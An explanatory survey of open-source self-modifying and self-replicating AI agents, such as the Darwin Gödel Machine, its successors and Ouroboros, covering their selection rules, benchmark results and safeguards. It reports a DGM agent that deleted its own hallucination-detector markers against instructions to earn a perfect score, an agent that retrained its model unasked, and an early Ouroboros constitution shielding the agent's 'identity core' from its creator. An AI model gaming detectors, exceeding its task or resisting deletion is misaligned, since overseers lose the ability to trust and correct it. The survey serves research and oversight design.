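# Open-source projects that aim at self-modifying or self-replicating AI agents

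## What these projects are and where they came from

An AI agent is a program that passes a goal to a language model and carries out the actions the model picks, such as running a command or editing a file. Most agents don't change their own code, but since 2023, independent developers and research groups have published agents that are meant to rewrite the program they run on and, in a few cases, to pay for their own servers and start copies of themselves. The code is open source, so anyone can download, run and change it. Some of these projects are academic research with benchmark results, while others are one person's experiment with no measurements.

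### The model and the harness

An agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. The model is a trained neural network, stored as a file of numbers called weights. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. The harness includes the instructions the model receives (the prompt), the functions it can call (the tools), the notes that carry over between sessions (the memory), and a loop that calls the model repeatedly.

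v0lka's *Agentity*, a very small project, shows the division clearly. It is a Python file that the developer says "can read, edit, and restart its own source code". If a user asks for the temperature in their city, the agent has no tool for finding the city or the weather, so it reads its own file and adds functions that look up the user's location from their internet address and fetch a forecast. It marks these functions as tools, and two standard programs check the edited file. The agent then saves the conversation, restarts from the new version, finds the new tools and answers the question. The model stays the same throughout. It runs on OpenAI's servers, and Agentity accesses it with a paid key.

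This counts as self-modification, which here means a lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness or weights and that governs how it later runs. Some changes last longer than others. Agentity, for example, works on a copy in a temporary folder, so the new tools survive the restart but the original file is unchanged.

The two checking programs look for coding errors and data of the wrong type, so a tool that fetched the weather for the wrong city could pass both. Every self-modifying agent needs some test like this to decide whether to keep a change, and these projects differ most in which test they use (the selection rule). It may be a benchmark score, a suite of software tests, a review by other models, or whether the agent can still pay its bills.

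Self-modification is different from writing code for a user. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent at round *t* as A(t) = (S, H, θ), where S is its stock of memory, skills, tools and context, H is the structure that organises its work, and θ is the weights. Running the agent on a task produces a piece of software, a record of what the agent did, and feedback such as test results. An update procedure turns the record and the feedback into a candidate agent. If the candidate passes the selection rule, it becomes A(t+1); otherwise A(t) stays in use. Fixing a user's bug changes only the software produced. The paper also excludes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, because improving the programs it works on does not by itself make it a self-modifying agent.

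Self-improvement is a stricter standard than self-modification. Zhou and colleagues propose that the new agent must score higher on average than the old one on the same tasks with the same budget. v0lka published no such comparison. Recursive self-improvement is stricter still, because the change must also make the agent better at producing further improvements, which a weather tool does not do. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) finds that some systems have achieved recursive self-improvement in limited settings, but that no study has yet established that it can accelerate reliably.

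### Text, code and weights

The shallowest change an agent can make to itself is to edit its text, meaning its prompts, its memory and its written instructions for recurring jobs. A bad note can mislead every later run, but a person can open the file and delete it. Text also affects the agent only through the model, so a note to ignore the spending limit does not remove a limit set in the code. Adding memory does not reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which gave an existing bug-fixing agent a memory of earlier tasks and failed to beat the version without one, probably because the stored examples distracted the model.

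Harness code is the next step up. It matters because code runs whether or not the model pays attention to it, and because the agent's own safeguards may be part of that code. Agentity has a single source file, so the check that guards each restart appears to sit in the file that the agent is free to edit. (v0lka describes the setup as "isolated (but not secure)", and the security note recommends a "non-isolated environment", which is presumably a slip for the opposite.)

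Code changes can also improve agents' performance substantially. In *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026), agents studied records of their own failures and proposed small edits to their harness, keeping only those that passed regression tests. The models stayed fixed. On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, pass rates for the three models rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, from 23.8% to 38.1%, and from 42.9% to 57.1%. The starting harness was deliberately minimal, so a well-built one would probably gain less.

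It is also unclear how well such gains transfer to other tasks. In *RRSI* (Lee, 2026), a method that limited how far the agent could tailor its edits to the test raised scores by up to 14.1 points on the tasks used for selection and up to 4.7 on five benchmarks of other kinds. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) likewise found the gains from harness changes unreliable, costly and inconsistent when moved to new settings.

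Retraining the model's weights is the deepest change an agent can make to itself, because it can alter behaviour that no prompt or tool reaches, including what the model refuses to do. It is also hard to inspect, since a person can't compare two files of several billion numbers line by line as they would two versions of a Python file. An owner who kept the old weights can restore them, but first has to notice that something went wrong. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the model as slower and longer-lasting, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse.

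Retraining of this kind usually requires an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run. With such a model, an agent that can change code can need little more to change the weights too. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model used by both the application and future instances of the agent, although nobody had told it to train anything.

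Most research targets the shallower layers. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues catalogued, 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the structure around the model, and 14 change the weights. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Zhou and colleagues would group Agentity's weather tool with memory and skills because it is a resource the agent can use, but it is also code in the agent's main file.

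### Copies with and without the weights

Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. An agent can do this without modifying its own code, and it can modify its code without replicating.

The most important difference between copies of an agent is whether they include the model's weights. A harness-only copy consists of the agent's code and memory, and it calls a model hosted elsewhere. It is technically easy to make because the files are small, an ordinary rented server can run them, and a single command downloads a public repository. But it needs an account with a model company, and every copy using that account stops working when the company closes it or the money runs out.

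A full replica has the weights as well. It needs far more storage and usually a machine with powerful graphics processors, so it is harder to set up and more expensive to run, but no model company can switch it off. Anyone who wants to stop it has to find the machine or persuade the firm that rents it out to shut it down. Full replication requires access to the weights, so an agent that runs on a hosted commercial model would have to steal them or move to a model whose weights it can access.

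### Which projects count

The group consists of projects whose own descriptions state self-modification or self-replication as the aim. They include Agentity; Ouroboros, an agent that reviews and commits its own code; and Automaton, an agent meant to pay for itself and copy itself.

The rule relies on what developers declare, which is a weakness because a developer can promise more than the code delivers or build the ability without mentioning it. A rule based on ability would be worse because any coding agent with permission to edit files can edit its own files if it can access them, so the rule would include most of the coding tools on the market.

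Two popular assistants are borderline cases. One is OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to a user's messaging apps, email and files. Its developers call it "your own personal AI assistant". It can extend itself with skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. This modifies the assistant's text and sometimes its code, but self-modification is a feature of the project rather than its goal.

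Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* comes closer to belonging in this group, because the company calls it "the self-improving AI agent". According to Nous Research, the agent writes a skill when it solves a hard problem and loads it again for similar tasks, which is a modest form of self-improvement. The company also markets it to ordinary users as an agent that "grows with you", with desktop apps and connections to Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp. Hermes would qualify on a strict reading of "self-improving", but the company is selling an assistant that remembers how it did things, so it is better described as a related project.

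The open-source harness from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is harder to classify. It is a developer preview for people who build agents, and it turns almost every part of an agent into a replaceable plug-in. One set of functions, called "self-modification", lets an agent inspect the system it is running on and attach new plug-ins. An essay in Chinese by 王 (2026), *DeepSeek Harness 真正赌的不是插件，而是AI 能不能修改自己*, argues that the design is really a bet on AI being able to modify itself. The essay adds that plug-ins make it easy to produce variations, but evolution also needs a way to select among them, and that part is still immature.

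### From proofs to benchmark scores

The idea of machines that replicate or improve themselves is older than language models. In the late 1940s John von Neumann developed a theory of self-reproducing machines that, as Ren and colleagues recount, separated the mechanism that does the building from the description it follows. The description can be copied and varied, so that one generation differs from the last. A public code repository is this kind of description. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) traces the hope of self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine able to design better machines. Weng traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008.

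Working attempts soon ran into the problem of selecting which changes to keep. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, stored its rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The program starts with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for code that would rewrite the program, along with a proof that running this code now yields higher utility than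 leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison with "leaving the program as it is" matters most because an unmodified program would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. From this Schmidhuber derives a theorem that each self-change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the resources available. But the machine must reject every improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof. A real machine, with limited time and memory, would miss many more improvements. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. It is hard to see what the axioms would look like for an agent with a large neural network inside, since no one can derive on paper how the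 network will respond to a reworded prompt.

Language models made it practical to drop the proof that Schmidhuber had required. Earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where almost every random change does damage, whereas a language model can read a program and suggest a plausible edit. In October 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short "improver" program that prompted a language model for better versions of a piece of code and kept the one that scored best. They then ran the improver on its own source code. The model's weights stayed fixed, and a score on test problems replaced the proof.

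Meanwhile, hobbyists had begun building harnesses. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. Both ran a model such as GPT-4 in a loop that split a goal into smaller tasks and worked through them. Neither was originally designed to rewrite itself, but they showed a large audience that one person could wrap a commercial model in a few Python files and get a program that kept working unattended. One user attracted a good deal of publicity by running AutoGPT under the name ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity.

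Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues published in 2024, joined the two lines with a language-model agent that modifies its own implementation while it runs. It kept the name of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but dropped the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine followed in 2025, along with a growing number of repositories from independent developers. Zhou and colleagues count two research methods for self-evolving coding agents in 2023, six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and 75 in 2026, with the third quarter still incomplete. They caution that their collection is curated and cannot establish how fast the whole field is growing. It also covers only research papers, so it would not include a repository like Agentity.

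People usually measure public interest in open-source agents in general by stars and forks on GitHub, the site that hosts most of the code. A star is a kind of bookmark, and a fork is a copy of a project that the user can change and run independently. OpenClaw's repository dates from 24 November 2025. By 30 January 2026 it had 117,532 stars and 16,578 forks, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. By mid-April it had about 359,000 stars and 73,100 forks.

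Those star and fork counts are enormous, but they measure attention, and they belong to an assistant at the edge of the group. Starring a project takes one click. Many forks never run, and the fork count leaves out people who download the code directly. Forks are not self-replication either, since a fork records an action by a GitHub account and doesn't show whether an agent has set up a working copy of itself. Neither count shows how many installed agents have ever changed their own code.

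## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own Python code and keeps a family tree of the resulting versions. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in May 2025. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required, and borrows from evolution the idea of keeping many variants instead of only the best one. Most later research systems either build on DGM's code or use it as the baseline to beat.

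### How the loop works

The DGM begins with one deliberately simple agent. The agent runs on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The system scores this agent on a coding benchmark, puts it in an archive, and then repeats the following cycle 80 times.

It starts by choosing a parent. Each agent *i* in the archive gets a weight:

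w(i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α(i) − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n(i))

Here α(i) is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and n(i) is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor raises the weight of high scorers, and the second lowers the weight of agents with many children. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine children that can still edit code, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of selection, so the search can always return to an old branch.

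A second model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the faulty patch and the benchmark's hidden tests, and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent edits its own code to fulfil the request, and the edited version is the child. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could pass on the answers, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

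Next, the system tests the child on the benchmark. To save money, it gives the child ten tasks first, and 50 more only if the child can still edit code. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks in the study, the child gets another 140 if it solves more than 40% and ranks in the archive's top two. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. A low score only makes an agent less likely to have children. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children could still edit code.

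The agent can change its harness, but not the model's weights, the diagnosis step, or the outer loop that keeps the archive, picks the parents and runs the tests. The useful changes were fairly mundane. One descendant replaced the whole-file editor with one that swaps an exact piece of text, and many later improvements built on that change. Others began to write several solutions and have a model pick the best, or to keep a record of what they had already tried.

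### Results and cost

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The evaluation used at most 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the best agent solved 50.0% of them, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations, meaning versions with one part removed. In one, the starting agent did all the editing, so its descendants never used their better tools on themselves. That version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one bad edit hampered everything after it, and it reached only 23.0%. A third variant kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as parent, and got 39.7%. Letting weaker agents be parents therefore seems to have mattered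 about as much as letting agents edit themselves. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each ablation cost about $10,000. Because spending wasn't equal, some of the DGM's lead over the ablations may come from extra testing. There is some evidence that the result is repeatable, at least on Polyglot, the cheaper benchmark. Three runs averaged 40.7% on the Polyglot tasks used during the search, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 38.0% for the reported run.

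These results are from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure. When Xia and colleagues at Google used it in 2026 to test RRSI, their self-improvement method, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 82.0% of the tasks before any self-modification, so 50% is no longer an impressive score. Models have probably also seen the tasks in training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged. The 30-point gain still shows how much a better harness could improve a 2025 model that started with a bare one.

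The public *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository has about 2,200 stars. It includes a warning that the program runs untrusted code written by a model, which "may still behave destructively". The researchers ran their experiments in isolated environments with time limits.

### A perfect score without a fix

In long sessions, the Claude model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case where the agent wrote a fake log of unit tests passing. The log became part of the agent's context, and it later acted as if its code had passed the tests.

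The researchers used the DGM to try to reduce hallucinated tool calls. They had the harness write special markers into the record whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2.0 for avoiding such imitations and using real tools. In a run of 150 iterations, one agent legitimately reached 1.67 through a series of changes that included removing invented tool output from the text. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The hallucinations continued, but the detector could no longer identify them.

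The agent couldn't see the detector's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when it could. It isn't clear that the cheating was deliberate in this case. The comments in the edited code describe a switch to a more structured log format, which a programmer might make innocently. But the detector still gave the change a perfect score, and scores determine which agents have more descendants. The archive keeps every code change, and the researchers caught this one by reading it.

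### Choosing parents by their descendants

Maxime Robeyns and colleagues published the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) at about the same time as the DGM. Like the DGM, SICA edits its whole codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits it as the first coding agent in which the same agent makes and receives the improvements. SICA builds on its best version so far, an approach Zhang and colleagues imitated in the DGM variant that always chose the top scorer.

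The DGM and SICA both assume that an agent that codes better will also have better descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by correlating the score each system used to pick parents with the best result among each agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.383 for the DGM and 0.274 for SICA. Better coders therefore tend to have better descendants, but the relationship is weak.

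The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates what Wang and colleagues call clade-metaproductivity, or CMP:

CMP(a) ≈ tasks passed by *a* and all its descendants / tasks attempted by *a* and all its descendants

Suppose that agent A solved six tasks out of ten and its two children solved four out of ten each. Its ratio is 14/30, or 47%. Agent B solved only four out of ten, but its two children solved seven and eight, so its ratio is 19/30, or 63%. The DGM would favour A as the next parent, and the HGM would favour B. The HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution that is wider when there have been few attempts, and picks the agent with the highest draw, so it doesn't always choose the highest ratio and agents with little evidence have an occasional chance. Wang and colleagues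 found a correlation of 0.778 between their estimate and the descendants' best results on SWE-bench, and 0.626 on Polyglot, after leaving out evidence that overlapped with the result they were predicting.

They then gave all three systems the same starting agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and a limit of 800 task attempts. HGM reached 56.7%, DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The gap between HGM and DGM is only two tasks, so it is weak evidence that HGM finds better agents. HGM's saving in computing is clearer. It used 517 processor-hours against DGM's 1,231, partly because it tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing a poor one early. SICA hit repeated errors after 360 attempts because its prompts no longer fitted in the model's context window. In a larger run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent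 also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with the exact CMP values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The last assumption removes most of what makes a Gödel machine impractical, so I would treat the theorem as a reason to use descendants' results rather than a guarantee about HGM.

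*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. In the DGM and HGM, each edit responds to one failed attempt, and the failure may be peculiar to that task. The Mendel system can also show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, which may reveal a common weakness. It can also show attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches, so that the one that failed can adopt what the other did right.

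The Mendel system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for HGM, using 200 task attempts and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. It reached 79.7% without the comparison between tasks and 74.6% without the comparison between agents, so both seem to help. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, at 78.3% against 73.3%, or three tasks out of 60. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense of these experiments limited the number of independent runs.

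### Gains that don't transfer

All these systems test their agents repeatedly on the same tasks, so the agents may overfit to them. A stress test in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) used the same 20 questions both to suggest changes and to check them. The average score on those questions rose by 24 points, but scores on 100 separate test questions did not rise as much.

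In the original DGM experiments, the agents' improvements mostly carried over to another benchmark and to other models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained little more than one point on that benchmark when Zhang and colleagues switched it to either of two Claude models.

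Google's Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI) is designed to prevent overfitting. It allows several edits at once in early rounds and fewer later, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. Before any testing, a critic model rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers. RRSI accepts a candidate only if its score is no further below the best so far than random variation would explain, and if any increase in running cost comes with a matching gain in score. It also marks for deletion any parts that have stopped helping.

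Xia and colleagues tested the effect of switching these safeguards off. Unrestricted evolution raised the score on the legal tasks used for selection from 89.4 to 92.8, but raised the average on three other workplace benchmarks only from 39.7 to 40.3. With the safeguards on, the scores were 90.5 and 43.6, so the agent that did worse on the selection tasks did better on the other three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used for selection, RRSI added 1.8 points to the starting score of 82.0%. Google released the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Le Fil IA's *Google Research publie RRSI en open source* (2026), an AI-written news summary.

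*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that tries to improve a coding agent without measuring its benchmark performance until the search is over. The agent reads its own source code, proposes seven improvements and builds a separate version of itself for each. Scripts check that each version runs and still has the functions it needs. The model then reads the valid versions, selects changes that fit together and writes them into a single new agent. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes a stricter set of technical checks.

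Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using the same starting agent and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM used results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, to guide their searches. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs for each evolved agent.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
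| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the benchmark they evolved on and almost nothing on the other two. Liu and colleagues saw similarly poor transfer when they moved an HGM agent from Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%. The Mendel agent rose to 26.7%. Transfer was better with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, with which the DGM gained six points on SWE-bench Verified and HGM gained eight on Polyglot. All these comparisons use small samples of tasks. Still, a large gain on the benchmark an agent evolved on is not enough to show that it has become a better programmer in general.

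An average ELITE run took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the DGM. But ELITE still depends on a selection rule. When Ren and colleagues removed the technical checks, the final score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below the agent's starting score.

### Are later agents better at improving?

Self-improvement is recursive only if agents also get better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that a better coder should be a better self-editor, because editing your own code is a coding task. Their DGM ablation gives this some support. Agents that edited themselves reached 50.0% on the benchmark, against 39.0% when the starting agent did all the editing, and 51.3% of their children could still edit code, against 32.5%. A more precise file editor, for example, would plausibly help an agent change its own files without breaking them. But the difference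 in spending complicates the comparison, and the weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found suggest that coding skill is a poor guide to the quality of later generations.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested the question more directly. The DGM's agent can't edit its instructions for diagnosing failures, which people wrote. A hyperagent puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, and it can rewrite both. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) contrasts hyperagents with RRSI and the DGM. RRSI passes on an improved harness and a history of edits, but its improvement procedure stays fixed. The DGM can edit the routines it uses to change its own code, and a hyperagent can also revise the instructions for producing its successor. The main hyperagent experiments still kept the weights, the tests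 and the method of choosing parents fixed.

This extra freedom didn't help with coding. The hyperagent system rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the original DGM had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. It made more difference in predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, where the hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71%, against zero for the unmodified DGM and 59% for a version that the researchers had adapted by hand. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant.

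The more important experiment tested the improver separately from the agent it was improving. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept an improver fixed, gave it a basic agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, and let it generate up to 50 new versions. They called the gain from the basic agent to the best new version "imp@50" and repeated each test five times. The original improver's median gain was zero. Improvers from earlier runs of the hand-adapted DGM, on paper review and robotics, also had gains of about zero. Improvers that had evolved as hyperagents on the same two subjects produced substantial gains, and a further test showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the improver and not from the task-solving code that came with it. The hyperagents had developed a memory that lasted between rounds and a way of tracking which versions did well, both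 of which could help with almost any task.

I think this is the best evidence that a later agent can be better at making improvements, and not just better at its job. But the basic grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an improver that had already encountered this problem in paper review might fix it quickly, which could explain some of the gain. The DGM's poor result shows that what it learned on two subjects outside coding didn't carry over to a third, but not that it fails to get better at improving coding agents.

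Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents' improvements can accumulate across runs, but they write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. Wen's September 2026 survey concluded the same about the field as a whole.

ELITE's results look more like diminishing returns. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. The gains were more spread out when the researchers started with an established harness and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. That agent scored 71.7% at the start, 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six.

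Gains in an agent's score can slow even while the improver keeps getting better, because the easy fixes tend to come first and no score can exceed 100%. A fairer test would freeze the improver from each generation, give each one the same fresh agent and budget, and see whether the gains grow from one generation to the next. The imp@50 experiment did part of this by comparing original improvers with evolved ones, but showing acceleration would require a longer series of generations.

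## Ouroboros, an agent that reviews and commits its own code

Ouroboros is an open-source agent that edits its own source code, has several language models review each edit, and restarts from the new version if they approve. Anton Razzhigaev, a language-model researcher affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow, launched it on 16 February 2026. In August, Razzhigaev and five co-authors published a detailed account of the system and its results. One co-author was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people may be unable to control advanced AI. Ouroboros is a single agent that can run for months and keeps the edits its reviewers approve, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine creates many versions of an agent and selects among them by their benchmark scores.

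Razzhigaev's *Ouroboros* (2026), the first release, described the agent as a "digital being", "not a coding assistant", with a constitution, a "background consciousness" and a persistent identity. In practice, the background consciousness was a loop that called a language model between tasks and was allotted 10% of the budget by default. The identity was a set of files that the agent reloaded after each restart. Razzhigaev also wrote that the agent had completed more than 30 rounds of changes to itself in its first 24 hours without human intervention.

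That version ran in Google Colab, an online service for running Python, and its owner controlled it through the messaging app Telegram. By late April there was a desktop version, joi-lab's *Ouroboros*, for Mac, Windows and Linux. Both have the permissive MIT licence. The project has a small following compared with OpenClaw's. SourcePulse's *ouroboros by razzant* listed 521 GitHub stars about two months after the launch. (An unrelated programming tool has the same name.)

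### From a bug to a restart

A bug from February illustrates the changes involved. Ouroboros divides work among several worker processes, numbered from zero, and stops any that exceed their time limit. One line of code treated zero as a missing value, so the program couldn't stop the first worker, and some tasks ran twice. Version 6.2.0 fixed the bug.

A repair like this can start in two modes. In "recursive free evolution", the agent's task is to improve itself, and the next round can be scheduled when one finishes. The owner turns this mode on with /evolve, which Razzhigaev marked "attention! burns money" in the February instructions. In "experience-driven evolution", the agent runs into a fault while doing other work or talking to people, then changes its code to remove the cause.

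The desktop version requires a plan for any sizeable change, and at least two different models have to vote on the plan. The agent then edits its own copy of the code, stored in Git, a system that records every version. A setting determines how much it may edit. In "light" mode it can't change its own code. In "advanced" mode it can change most of the code, but not the constitution, the safety files or certain other core parts. In "pro" mode it can edit those too, but reviewers still have to approve the result.

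Ordinary scripts first check the change, including its version number and the size of the code. The program also computes a fingerprint of the change, a short string that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered even one character. Three models then review the change, and a fourth can compare it with the rest of the codebase. In the August system, this comparison happens only if the owner has selected the larger of two context settings.

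After the review, the program computes the fingerprint again and abandons the commit if the fingerprint has changed, so the agent can't get approval for one edit and commit another. A change also fails if too few reviewers respond. According to *Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* (2026), a blog post comparing the project with OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, when reviewers reject a change, the system records their objections and the agent can try again. When they approve it, the agent commits the edit and restarts. The new version has to pass health checks, and if it crashes, the system goes back to an earlier version.

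This procedure is much more careful than Agentity's two checking programs, but the reviewers may not be very independent. If an owner has an account with only OpenAI or only Anthropic, the desktop version by default fills the three reviewer slots with two models, including the agent's own main model. If the owner has also chosen the same model for main and light tasks, that model fills all three slots. The developers acknowledge that reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

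A reviewer can judge whether the worker bug is gone and whether the repair breaks anything nearby, but approval doesn't measure whether the agent has become better at its work. Showing self-improvement would take a separate test, such as a benchmark.

### The constitution, the budget and the stop command

Ouroboros has a written constitution, BIBLE.md, which the agent rereads on every pass through its task loop. Reviewers also judge changes against it. The constitution covers both character and engineering. Two of its principles are to fix whole classes of error instead of single instances and to keep the code simple.

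In February the document had nine principles, and the principle of agency, which described the agent as "a becoming personality", overrode all the others. Version 5.2.0 added that no command, not even one from the creator, could delete the agent's "identity core". A rewrite in April expanded the list to 13 numbered principles, two of which now only refer to other principles. By August, the principle of agency had been limited so that the agent may not use it to avoid review and the operator keeps the authority to shut down, roll back or replace the system.

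The August wording is clearly safer, but a model may still not follow it. Anyone with access to the computer could have deleted the file in February, regardless of the constitution's wording. The model's agreement to a shutdown matters less than whether the shutdown depends on the model at all.

Most messages from the owner go to the language model, but the program handles the stop command, /panic, first and halts every process before the agent can respond. The August design gives the operator a separate private channel for such commands, so that members of the public talking to the agent can't use them. The constitution also forbids the agent from delaying the stop through any code, prompt or argument.

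The owner also sets a spending limit in dollars. In the August system, this limit lies outside the part of the agent that evolves. That is useful because the agent's accounting can be wrong even without bad intent. According to the February change log, the budget tracker missed the background loop's spending until version 6.0.0, which could have let the agent overspend, and counted other costs twice until version 6.2.0. An owner can set a simpler limit that the agent's accounting can't affect by prepaying for a limited amount of model use with automatic top-ups off.

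### Hope's first 161 days

The longest public deployment of Ouroboros is an agent called Hope, which has run since late February in free evolution mode. People can talk to it through seven channels, including email. They point out faults and suggest changes, but the agent decides which suggestions to pursue. The developers report these totals up to 6 August 2026:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---:|
| Days in operation | 161 |
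| Human participants | about 3,600 |
| Public messages handled | 222,474 |
| Voice calls | 3,166 |
| Emails | 5,507 |
| Spending on models | $110,600 |
| Reviewed attempts at self-modification | 1,522 |
| Self-modification commits | 1,085 |
| Share of commits written by the agent | 94.2% |
| Lines of published code | 175,755 |

The spending comes to about $687 a day, which is about $102 per commit or 50 cents per public message. The $102 isn't the cost of a self-modification, because the same money also paid for hundreds of thousands of messages and thousands of phone conversations. Calculating what Hope's changes to itself cost would require tracking spending on evolution and conversation separately.

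The agent averaged nearly seven self-modification commits a day. This is good evidence that an agent can keep rewriting a large program for months and still run, at least when people are watching it. The 94.2% figure reflects only who wrote the commits. Some of the ideas behind the agent's commits presumably came from complaints or suggestions by its 3,600 human contacts.

Reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of the agent's attempts to commit code. At that rate, only about 556 of the 1,522 attempts over the whole period would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. So either reviewers were more lenient earlier, or many commits weren't counted as reviewed attempts. The constitution does exempt one type of commit from review, the type that restores an earlier version reviewers had already approved.

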